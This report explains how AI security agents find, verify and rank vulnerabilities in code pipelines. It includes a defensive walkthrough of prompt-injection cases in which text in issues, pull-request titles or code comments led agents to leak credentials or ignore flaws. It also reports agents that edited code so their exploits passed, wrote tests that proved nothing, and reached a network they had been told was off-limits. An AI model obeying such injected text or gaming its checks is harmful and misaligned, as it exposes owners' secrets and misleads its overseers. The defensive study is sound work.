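# Running privileged AI agents in code pipelines to find and fix vulnerabilities: the guardrails and how well they hold

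## Pipelines, vulnerabilities and agents

Software companies have used automated tools to find security flaws for decades, and since 2025 many have also used AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a shell, a file editor or an interface to the code repository. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits. A security agent searches source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the program's owner never meant to allow. It often runs a test attack to prove that a flaw is real, and then it proposes a fix. Some of these agents hold privileges inside the automated systems that build and release software. Security teams therefore put guardrails around them, which are limits on what the agents can read, run, contact and change, and checks on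 what they produce.

### From a code change to a release

Suppose a developer corrects the way a web shop calculates discounts. The developer saves the edit as a commit, a recorded change with an author and a message, and uploads it to the shared repository on a host such as GitHub. The commit goes onto a branch, a parallel version of the code, so the main version doesn't change. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review before someone merges it into the main version.

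Opening the pull request starts the CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated steps that build, test and release software whenever code changes. Each job executes on a runner, a machine or container that fetches the code, does the job and reports the result. Runners need credentials, which become more valuable towards the end of the pipeline.

| Stage | What the runner does | Credentials typically within its reach |
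|---|---|---|
| Pull request opens | Fetches the code and the outside libraries it depends on, builds the program, runs the tests | A token for the repository; often a password for a private package store |
| Reviewer merges the change | Builds the final version and stores it | A repository token that may allow writing; a key to the store of finished builds |
| Release | Signs the build, publishes it or installs it on servers | A signing key, a publishing token, a login to the company's cloud account |

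An agent that works on the runner adds one more, a key to the model provider's service.

Programs that run in a job can usually reach whatever that job can reach. These programs include tests, build scripts and the install scripts of outside libraries, so a pull request is in effect a request to run somebody's code, and on a public project anyone can make one. By default, GitHub withholds stored secrets from jobs that an outsider's pull request starts and gives those jobs a read-only token, but project owners can choose a trigger that lifts both limits.

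### Vulnerability management and its scanners

Security teams call their side of this work vulnerability management. They usually find flaws, confirm that each one is real, rank them and then fix them, though they never fix them all.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a shared catalogue of flaws in published software. It gives each flaw one identifier, so that vendors, scanners and customers can all refer to it the same way. For example, CVE-2026-29198 is a flaw in the chat server Rocket.Chat that lets an attacker skip authentication and gain administrator rights. GitHub keeps a parallel set of records, the GitHub Security Advisories. A flaw that a company finds and fixes in its own unreleased code normally gets neither a CVE identifier nor a GitHub advisory.

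The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what privileges or user help it requires, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The Rocket.Chat flaw scores 9.8. The base score doesn't account for where a particular company runs the software or whether anyone is attacking it.

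That omission matters for ranking. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives a sample formula that treats CVSS as one input of three:

Final score = 0.20 × vulnerability + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat

Each input runs from 0 to 100, and each organisation sets its own weights. The vulnerability input is the CVSS base score times ten. The asset input is 100 for an internet-facing system with customer data and 25 for an internal one with nothing sensitive. The threat input is 100 if relevant attackers already exploit the flaw and 25 if exploitation is theoretical and highly complex. With weights of 0.2 for vulnerability and 0.4 each for asset and threat, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and 25 on the other two inputs gets 19.6 + 10 + 10 = 39.6. A 6.5 flaw with 100 on both gets 13 + 40 + 40 = 93, so the team should fix it first.

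Two older kinds of scanner supply most of the findings. Static application security testing (SAST) examines source code without running it, looking for patterns that people have written rules for, such as text from a web form that reaches a database query unchecked. It can flag code that no attacker could reach. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) sends requests to the running program and checks the responses, so it misses flaws in any code those requests don't reach. Together they produce more findings than people can work through. Czarniak describes vulnerability teams as already overwhelmed before agents add more.

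### What an agent adds, and where it runs

Unlike a rule-based scanner, an agent can follow a value through many files, read the design documents and the history of past fixes, guess what might break, and then test the guess. The test is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that shows a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide drawn from work with security teams, reports that non-exploitable findings dropped significantly once teams gave the agent a place to compile code, run tests and try its PoCs. The same agent can then write the fix.

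Sources disagree about how far an agent's judgement extends. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Security* product page that the tool will catch flaws in business logic and access control that pattern-matching tools miss. Czarniak expects agents to misjudge such flaws, because the rule that the code breaks is often unwritten, and because a model reading a long input can lose track of a safety check hundreds of lines below the risky code. Czarniak would keep SAST and DAST for routine checks and save intensive agent audits for important components where success produces an unmistakable sign, such as a crash. Anthropic sells the scanner and Mandiant sells human-led threat modelling, so both companies have a commercial interest in the question.

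Teams run these agents in three places, and the choice settles much of the risk.

In an editor, the agent runs on the developer's own machine, usually with the developer's logins and with the developer watching at least some of the time. On a pipeline runner, it starts automatically whenever a pull request arrives, reads the request's contents, and runs unwatched in the same environment as the job's credentials. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) describes one such setup, which connects Claude Security to GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. The remaining option is a separate scanning harness, where the security team copies the code into an isolated environment and lets agents search it for hours, away from the systems that release software. Those agents still read untrusted code, but they don't need a signing key or a deployment login.

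The main products differ in how much of the loop they cover:

- Claude Security, from Anthropic, scans a repository, tries to disprove its own findings and proposes patches that a person must approve. It entered public beta in April 2026, and according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, the version of 21 October checks every code change after a first full scan but is open only to Enterprise customers for now.
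- OpenAI announced its security agent as Aardvark in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, when it became a research preview.
- Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025 as a research agent that writes and checks patches, with human researchers reviewing each one before it goes to a project.
- GitHub's autofix drafts repairs for the alerts that the company's code scanner raises.

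These products have moved closer to developers' everyday work during 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that Claude Security now also tracks fixes and detects when an old flaw returns. By December, GitHub was presenting pull request checks, Copilot reviews and whole-repository scans as parts of one offering, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*. Large users also build on the models directly. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* that Cloudflare uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to automate finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

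### Why teams adopt agents

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time-to-exploit was minus seven days in 2025. Time-to-exploit counts the days from a patch's release to the first exploitation, so a negative value means that exploitation began before the patch was released. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

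This number covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws never are. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that when Mandiant measured five days for 2023, its sample contained 138 vulnerabilities, 97 of which attackers had used as zero-days (before a patch existed). The mean therefore describes how early attackers exploit the flaws they choose, and a few very early attacks can pull it down. Czarniak writes that vulnerabilities are "often" exploited a week before a patch exists, which is more than a mean can support. Installing patches faster doesn't help when no patch exists, so a negative figure is a reason to find flaws before attackers do, which is the job teams want agents for.

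Patching speed matters for the other flaws. The security firm VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's CVE entry to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

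It is less clear whether AI is behind the attackers' speed. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. By September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, covered in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, showed that attackers were as likely to exploit flaws AI had found as other flaws. These findings are compatible, since AI may speed up attacks generally even if attackers pay no special attention to the flaws that defenders' models find.

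AI models have become good at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) calculates that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026. This was roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that began a large search of widely used software under the name Project Glasswing. Different models can also increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this rediscovery as a reason to cut the time between telling a project's maintainers about a serious flaw and telling the public from 90 days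 to 30, for reports made from January 2027.

Fixes have lagged far behind disclosures. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, about 6%. The reports went to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the dashboard itself listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities across 680 projects, with 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled to about 12%, but reports without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

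That last number overstates how many real flaws remain open. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without a check by one of the outside firms that Anthropic pays to review findings, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers have also had little time to fix the flaws reported recently. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if few users install it. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It put the number marked fixed at only 217 and noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free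 scanning service. By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed, which gives teams a reason to let agents write patches too, and so to give them more access.

### Prompt injection and the core difficulty

More access is risky because agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in content an agent reads is followed as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. Database programmers faced a similar problem years ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, but language models have no equally firm separation.

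Czarniak advises teams to treat the code a security agent reads as untrusted input, even when it is their own, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or an outside library. Those instructions might tell the agent to ignore a vulnerability, so that the flaw stays in place and the agent reports no problem. They might also tell it to send out its environment variables, where pipelines often keep credentials.

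Removing an agent's access would remove the danger, but also most of the agent's usefulness. An agent that cannot run code cannot prove that a flaw is exploitable, and one that cannot write to a branch cannot open a pull request with a fix. A team can reduce these rights substantially, but an agent with none of them can only scan code and describe what it finds.

Testing an agent beforehand helps less than testing ordinary software, because an agent does not behave the same way every time. Anthropic tells teams to expect new findings even when they rescan unchanged code. An attack can likewise work on some attempts and fail on others. If an injected instruction works on one attempt in a hundred, and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

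Agents can also overstep their limits with no attacker present. One team that worked with Anthropic incorrectly told its model that it had no network access, and the model discovered that it could fetch from GitHub. Anthropic advised enforcing such limits through code and configuration.

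## How agents find, confirm and rank vulnerabilities

Security agents flag many more suspected flaws than real ones, so a large part of a scanning harness exists to sort them. Anthropic's guide for security teams comes with example code, including a small harness that scans a codebase autonomously. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a much bigger system, which the internet infrastructure company runs on its own software. The two designs are mostly alike, but they differ in how they handle findings that no agent can prove.

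### From source code to report

Up to the report, Anthropic's guide sets out roughly these stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The source code at one fixed version, with the same library versions as production | A snapshot of the built program, from which every scan starts |
| Reconnaissance | The code and the threat model | A division of the code into areas, such as endpoints or components |
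| Parallel search | One area per agent, plus the threat model and past results | Structured findings, with a PoC where the agent managed to build one |
| Verification | The PoC or written finding, and the code | A verdict on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw |
| Deduplication | Findings from all the agents | One entry per root cause |
| Report | The remaining entries and the threat model | A short ranked list with an owner for each flaw |

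The build stage pins every software version because otherwise a scan can find flaws in software that nobody is running. One team's agent reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one in production. An engineer noticed the mismatch while reading the transcript. The build takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agents can later run attacks safely.

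Reconnaissance matters because parallel agents tend to find the same easy bugs. Teams that simply added more agents told Anthropic that the returns soon diminished, and one got "tons of issues" that were mostly duplicates. Giving each agent its own area spreads the search out. A final pass then reads all the findings and looks for flaws that span several areas. Cloudflare divides the search more finely, by both area and type of attack, and has an agent order new searches wherever coverage looks thin. If an attacker can reach a flaw in a shared component from outside, the system also searches the other repositories that use that component.

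The search agents work best with short instructions. Anthropic found that agents discovered fewer novel bugs when given long checklists, and it recommends stating the goal and context and leaving the method to the model. It also suggests giving agents conventional scanners as tools. Cloudflare gave its agents Semgrep, a static scanner, but in a month of runs they never used it and instead read the code and ran it.

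Cloudflare estimates that one run of its original, simpler tool found about half the bugs that several runs would catch, and that the ones it found tended to be less subtle. Repeating the scan will help less if every run misses the same subtle bugs than if the misses are random.

### Why the verifier starts afresh

Anthropic first asked its search agents to check their own findings, but the agents discarded real flaws that a separate verifier would have confirmed. It now advises teams to have the search agent report anything plausible and a separate verifier try to prove each report wrong.

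The verifier is a new agent in a new container, with no access to the search agent's files or conversation. It receives the code and either the PoC or, if there is none, the written finding. Teams withhold the search agent's reasoning because a model that reads an argument for a flaw may simply agree with it. The verifier needs the code to look for protections the search agent missed, such as an earlier check on the input or a login step.

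Starting from clean code also prevents a kind of cheating that Cloudflare saw, in which agents edited the source code until their exploits worked and then reported the bugs they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now runs every PoC against the original code and requires the search agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. Before the report goes to a validator, ordinary code confirms that the files it names exist. After that, a different model judges the findings again, on the theory that it won't share the first model's blind spots. Cloudflare gives no figures for how much the second model adds.

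Across the teams that worked with Anthropic, an adversarial verifier roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings. Requiring the verifier to also build a working proof of concept brought the false-positive rate close to zero. These figures come from practitioners' reports, not controlled trials, and Anthropic gives no sample sizes or comparison group. They also cover only the flaws that agents reported, so they don't show how many the agents missed. Cloudflare declines to estimate that number because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

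### Threat models for agents

A working exploit doesn't prove that a finding is worth fixing. One of Anthropic's partner teams had a false-positive rate of 40% on a large project, even though its findings were reproducible and its proof-of-concept exploits worked. The developers had dismissed the false positives because they didn't fit the project's threat model. A threat model is a written statement of what a system protects, from whom, and which inputs it trusts. For instance, if a program trusts its configuration file, an attack that begins by editing that file may not count as a vulnerability. "False positive" can therefore mean a flaw that nobody can exploit or one that the owners don't consider a flaw, and a working exploit rules out only the first.

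Another team reported that 90% of the model's findings were exploitable where the threat model was well defined. In a talk on the same work, Anthropic suggested a lower target of above 75%. The threat model may not fully explain the high rate, because systems with good documentation may also be easier to build and test. Still, Cloudflare's results also suggest that context helps. Its validators' rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to better context from the reconnaissance stage.

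Anthropic recommends drafting the threat model from the code, the documents and past flaws, then having the AI model interview someone who knows the system. *The vulnerability detection agent* (Yan, 2026) demonstrates this on a 45-line C program with three planted memory flaws. Claude drafted a threat model from the code and listed questions the code couldn't answer, such as who supplies the input file. The scripted answers were that the program runs only on the user's own machine, that an attacker controls the file (it might be an email attachment), and that nothing isolates the program from the rest of the user's account. Claude then rated the impact of the three memory flaws as critical. Another threat was that the program will open any file path it receives. Claude changed the likelihood of this threat from unknown to low, because whoever chooses the path already has the user's access.

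Past flaws can also help find new ones. One partner team summarized hundreds of old vulnerabilities and fixes as short hints, then asked the model whether each fix was complete and whether the developers had applied it everywhere. The team found three exploitable flaws in an hour.

Czarniak is less confident that documents can supply the missing context. Company documentation is often out of date or contradictory, and an agent that retrieves an old diagram may confidently describe a protection that no longer exists. People also ask questions that a search for bugs doesn't cover, such as why a service has permission to read so much of a database. A mistake in the threat model can also hide flaws. Anthropic notes that a line such as "we trust authenticated clients" can remove a whole class of critical findings, which helps only if the line is true.

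### Binary and architectural oracles

An agent also needs an oracle, a signal that shows whether an attempted exploit worked. Czarniak distinguishes binary oracles from architectural ones. A binary oracle gives an observable yes or no. For example, if a C program copies more data into an area of memory than it can hold, a memory sanitiser, which detects such errors, stops the program and reports the fault. The agent doesn't need to know what the program is for to recognise the fault.

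An architectural oracle requires knowledge of how the system is supposed to behave. Suppose a customer logs in to a web shop, changes the invoice number in a request and receives another customer's invoice. Nothing crashes, and the server sends the same page it would send to an employee in the billing department. The response is a flaw only because the company's rules don't allow the customer to see that invoice. When such an attack fails, the agent can't tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attempt was badly made. Czarniak adds that a malformed attempt might crash an unrelated process, which the agent then mistakes for success.

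Agents have had some of their largest successes in software where memory errors give a yes-or-no signal. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April 2026 Firefox releases, up from about 20 a month in 2025, according to the write-up of Anthropic's talk. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber model identified over 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges.

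The evidence from late 2026 on access-control flaws falls between Anthropic's claim that Claude Security catches them and Czarniak's expectation that agents will often misjudge them. In *ABSENTIA*, Arlindo L. (2026) tested a harness that leads general-purpose agents systematically through a web application. The test paired each of 30 published access-control flaws from 25 repositories with its fix, and a tool earned full credit only if it flagged the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. ABSENTIA found 19 of the flaws and earned full credit for 17. A verifier model confirmed only 51% of everything ABSENTIA reported.

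A misleading check in the code may make the task harder. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) counted how often agents found a confirmed access-control flaw for the right reason:

| Code around the flaw | Claude agent | Codex agent |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond login | 22 of 43 (51%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| A check that leaves the access open | 12 of 32 (38%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. The same paper paired 31 real fixes with near misses, altered fixes that leave the access open. Claude told 24 of the pairs apart, Codex 23, and FLINT, the paper's specialised detector, 18. Agents may therefore judge a check fairly well once they examine it closely, and miss more flaws by not examining the right check than by misjudging it. That would fit Arlindo L.'s argument that an agent's search of an application is undirected without a harness.

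Teams can build a pass-or-fail test (a binary oracle) for some of these flaws. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes a tool that logs in to a recruitment service as two different users, creates a job application as each, and then has one user request the other's. If the server returns it, the tool has confirmed the flaw. The tool raised no false alarms on a properly protected version of the service, although both this version and the vulnerable one were synthetic. The test works because it checks a simple, written rule that each user may see only their own applications.

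Flaws in more complicated permissions take more work to confirm. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) assembled 46 flaws from six applications and found that existing test suites rarely cover the operations and user roles involved, so the study had to supply separate oracle programs. A language model drafted these programs, which the paper lists as a threat to the validity of its results. The line between Czarniak's two categories is thus less fixed than they suggest, because a logic flaw becomes easier to confirm once somebody states the rule precisely enough to test. However, an agent that writes the rule itself may get it wrong.

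### No working test, no ticket

Czarniak proposes testing each finding automatically before an agent sends it to an engineer. The agent must write a reproducible program that attempts the exploit, and the pipeline runs it in an isolated sandbox. If the program fails, whether from a syntax error or an unsuccessful attack, the system discards the ticket. If it succeeds, an engineer reviews the finding, because the exploit may work only in code that no attacker can reach or may require the attacker to already have administrator rights.

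The rule needs limits on time and attempts. Without them, an agent can keep rewriting a failing test indefinitely and run up a large bill on one dead end. Cloudflare caps the number of tasks per repository and runs them with 50 to 200 workers. The initial search accounts for almost all the cost, and each further pass to fill gaps costs roughly half as much. A full scan of a complex repository takes hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare therefore runs full scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking individual pull requests.

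Both the routing rule and the limits can hide real vulnerabilities. Anthropic points out that failing to produce a working PoC does not prove a finding false. The agent may have written a poor test or run out of attempts, the sandbox may lack a database that the real system uses, or the flaw may have no binary oracle. The routing rule treats all these cases as if the flaw did not exist. Czarniak warns about false negatives from novel flaws that the agent never notices, but the rule also creates false negatives by discarding flaws that the agent did notice.

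Anthropic advises teams to keep such findings and label them as unproven. Cloudflare has a stricter rule, which treats a finding without a working PoC as fake, but it also has a category for plausible findings that a person should try to reproduce. Its agents can request missing equipment through a wishlist, and when somebody supplies the item, the system runs the same task again. Agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times across 128 repositories, in one case to ask for a FreeBSD virtual machine. Missing equipment may be a common reason that findings lack a PoC.

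Whether to discard unproven findings should depend on the code. For a C program that reads image files, an agent with a memory sanitiser will often get a clear answer, so discarding unproven findings saves reviewers a lot of time at a modest risk. For a login service, the same rule would favour flaws that crash the program over those that let the wrong person in. Czarniak's own list of good targets for agent audits includes authentication services, where a failure would be serious enough to justify having people check noisy findings. Keeping unproven findings for those services in a separate queue, with a fixed amount of reviewers' time, would fit that advice better than deleting them automatically.

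### When the provider blocks the work

Sometimes a finding has no PoC because the model refused to write one. Providers restrict offensive security work because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same exploit. According to Czarniak, many providers block or slow down automated attack testing by default. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can stop legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across the leading models.

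An agent is more likely to be blocked when it tries to confirm a flaw than when it searches for one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that teams can review code, patch known issues and triage alerts with the generally available models, but may need special access to validate exploits. Under Czarniak's routing rule, the system would discard a finding if the model refused to confirm it. Cloudflare's system could record an empty run as completed because some service errors arrived as text inside an apparently successful response. A refusal can also look like a normal reply, so a harness should detect refusals and record them separately from failed exploits.

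OpenAI offers verified defenders two levels of access through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives them general-purpose models without the outer filters on security requests, and OpenAI recommends it for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and validating patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research. OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits together:

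| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference here because the general model still refused. However, OpenAI chose these requests for their difficulty and sensitivity, so the figures don't show how often a model would refuse to write a simple test that makes a program crash. In November 2026 the company introduced a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that access is again limited to authorised security researchers.

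Anthropic has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
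| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

A harness that only confirms its own findings appears to fit Defense Access, while a team that wants agents to develop full exploits would need Red Team Access. Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID. Organisations provide registration details and attest to controls such as multi-factor authentication. An in-house red team must also provide evidence of its organisation's security programme and its own expertise. Consultancies need separate approval before they use the access for clients. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and no tier permits denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

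Verified access can conflict with Czarniak's advice that companies insist on zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their code or findings. The advice is meant to keep this material from being used to train a model. Anthropic requires data retention for its programme to monitor for misuse, unless an organisation already has an exemption for the Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models. Retaining data for monitoring differs from training on it, but details of unpatched flaws still stay with the provider for some time. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

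### From confirmed flaws to a ranked list

Many confirmed findings turn out to be the same flaw. Anthropic suggests first using ordinary code, which takes little compute, to group findings of the same type that lie within ten lines of each other in the same file. A model then decides the harder cases by root cause. For example, reports of a missing login check on different pages are duplicates if the whole application lacks the check, but distinct if each page needs its own repair. A harness that also writes patches can check for duplicates by testing whether the patch for one finding stops the PoC for another.

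At Cloudflare's scale, comparing every pair of findings would be impractical. A pool of 13,841 findings contains about 96 million pairs. Ordinary code therefore uses details such as the affected files and functions to draw up a short list of possible matches for each finding, and an agent examines only those. Cloudflare's lifetime figures in June 2026 were:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the main harness | 20,799 |
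| Survived validation | About 12,057 |
| Combined pool, after adding another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
| Wrong repository or low risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool, even after the main harness had merged some of its own. Agents did most of this sorting, so the last figure is the number of findings ready for engineers, not the number of flaws people have confirmed.

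The next step is to judge how serious each flaw is. Models tend to exaggerate severity when they can't see a system's other protections. Anthropic has the model answer questions before it rates a flaw, including whether an attacker can reach the code, what preconditions the attack needs, and how many people it would affect. Otherwise the model may label a familiar type of flaw critical and then tailor its reasons to the label. As a starting point, a flaw that anyone can exploit remotely with no preconditions is high or critical. One or two preconditions make it medium, and three or more, or a purely local attack, make it low.

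These thresholds need adjusting for each system. The threat model for Yan's small C program rated the impact of its flaws as critical because a malicious email attachment could take over the user's account. Read literally, the thresholds would have made the flaws low, since the program runs only on the user's machine. In Anthropic's talk, an agent rated a database flaw in an imaginary order service as high in both impact and likelihood, but a human reviewer lowered the likelihood because the service was internal and a firewall blocked that kind of attack. The flaw remained in the code, and adding those facts to the threat model keeps the next scan from overrating its likelihood again.

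Czarniak's risk score formalises the same idea, but it works poorly with the routing rule. The threat input is at least 75 whenever a PoC exists, and every finding that passes the rule has one. If the formula is applied literally, the earlier example of a CVSS 9.8 flaw on an unimportant internal system rises from 39.6 to 59.6 as soon as an agent proves it, even if no outsider knows about it. The threat input can also only vary between 75 and 100, which changes the final score by at most 10 points, compared with 30 before. A team could avoid this by giving 75 only to flaws with a public PoC.

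Czarniak offers the formula mainly for known flaws in commercial software and infrastructure, where much of the information already exists. For example, teams can use scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a given CVE. A new flaw in a company's own code usually has no public record, so the team or its agent must estimate the flaw's severity and the threat.

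## How a privileged agent is hijacked or oversteps its task

An agent with the access to find and fix flaws can also cause harm. Sometimes an outsider takes control of it through text it reads, and sometimes it goes further than its task requires with no attacker involved. Researchers and companies have published detailed accounts of both since late 2025.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data from any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker hides an instruction in the content, and the agent collects the data and sends it out.

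A pipeline agent on a public repository often meets all three of Willison's conditions from the start. It has access to private data, including the runner's credentials, and it reads untrusted content, which is whatever outsiders write in the repository. It can also send data out without an open internet connection, because anyone can read the comments it posts and often the job's logs. An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests and replies in a comment therefore meets the conditions even behind a strict firewall.

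Some kinds of harm don't require all three parts of the trifecta. Czarniak's example of a code comment that tells a scanner to ignore a vulnerability requires neither private data nor a way to send data out. An agent that can write to the repository can also do damage by changing the code, without sending data out.

### Where outsiders' text enters

| Text | Who can write it | How it reaches the agent |
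|---|---|---|
| Issues and their comments | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | The harness puts it in the prompt, or the agent fetches it |
| Pull requests, including titles, commit messages and changed code | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | The same ways, often in a job that starts automatically |
| Code comments and documentation | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted | The agent reads it while searching the code |
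| Outside libraries | Their maintainers, or whoever takes over a maintainer's account | The job installs them, and the agent may read their source |
| Instruction files | Anyone whose changes are in the copy that the job fetches | The harness loads them as guidance before work begins |

The agent has to read most of this text to do its job, so a team can't simply block it. The danger remains even if the agent fetches the text with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 write-up by Rein Daelman for the security company Aikido, reports tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in pipelines that let anyone start it. An outsider could almost always make the agent leak a privileged GitHub token, even when it had fetched the text itself.

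A vetted tool can still feed an agent malicious text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but loads a poisoned README file into the agent's context. Malicious instructions can even come from a legitimate user, as happened in an internal exercise where a researcher phished an Anthropic employee.

Automation makes these attacks easier. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page must wait for a user to ask an agent about that page, but one who opens an issue or pull request can start a pipeline agent immediately. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studies pipelines in which outsiders' contributions start agents that hold repository credentials, and nobody approves the run first.

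### Demonstrated leaks

Daelman's main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent. When someone opened an issue, a pipeline job gave the issue's title and body to a Gemini model for sorting. Google handled the text in a way that prevents ordinary command injection, where a shell runs an attacker's text as a command, but this can't stop a model from following instructions in the same text.

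The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token, and it could edit issues. In Aikido's test, which used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, the agent wrote the Gemini and GitHub credentials into the body of the issue. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido also found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, though it had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows. Aikido sells a scanner for the pattern, which gives it a reason to stress how common the problem is.

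In April 2026, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Comment And Control*, showed similar weaknesses in three widely used products:

| Product | What it trusted | What the test exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request titles | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | Rated the flaw 9.4 (critical), blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation, paid $100 |
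| Gemini CLI Action | Issue titles, bodies and comments | A Gemini API key | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Issue text, including parts that GitHub's display hides | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Closed the report, reopened it after an objection, paid $500 |

Claude Code Security Review is an agent that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It put each pull request's title directly into its prompt, had no restrictions on its tools and inherited every credential in the job. Anthropic replied that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan argues that blocking one command achieves little when another can reveal the same credentials, and recommends allowing an agent only the tools, secrets and destinations it needs.

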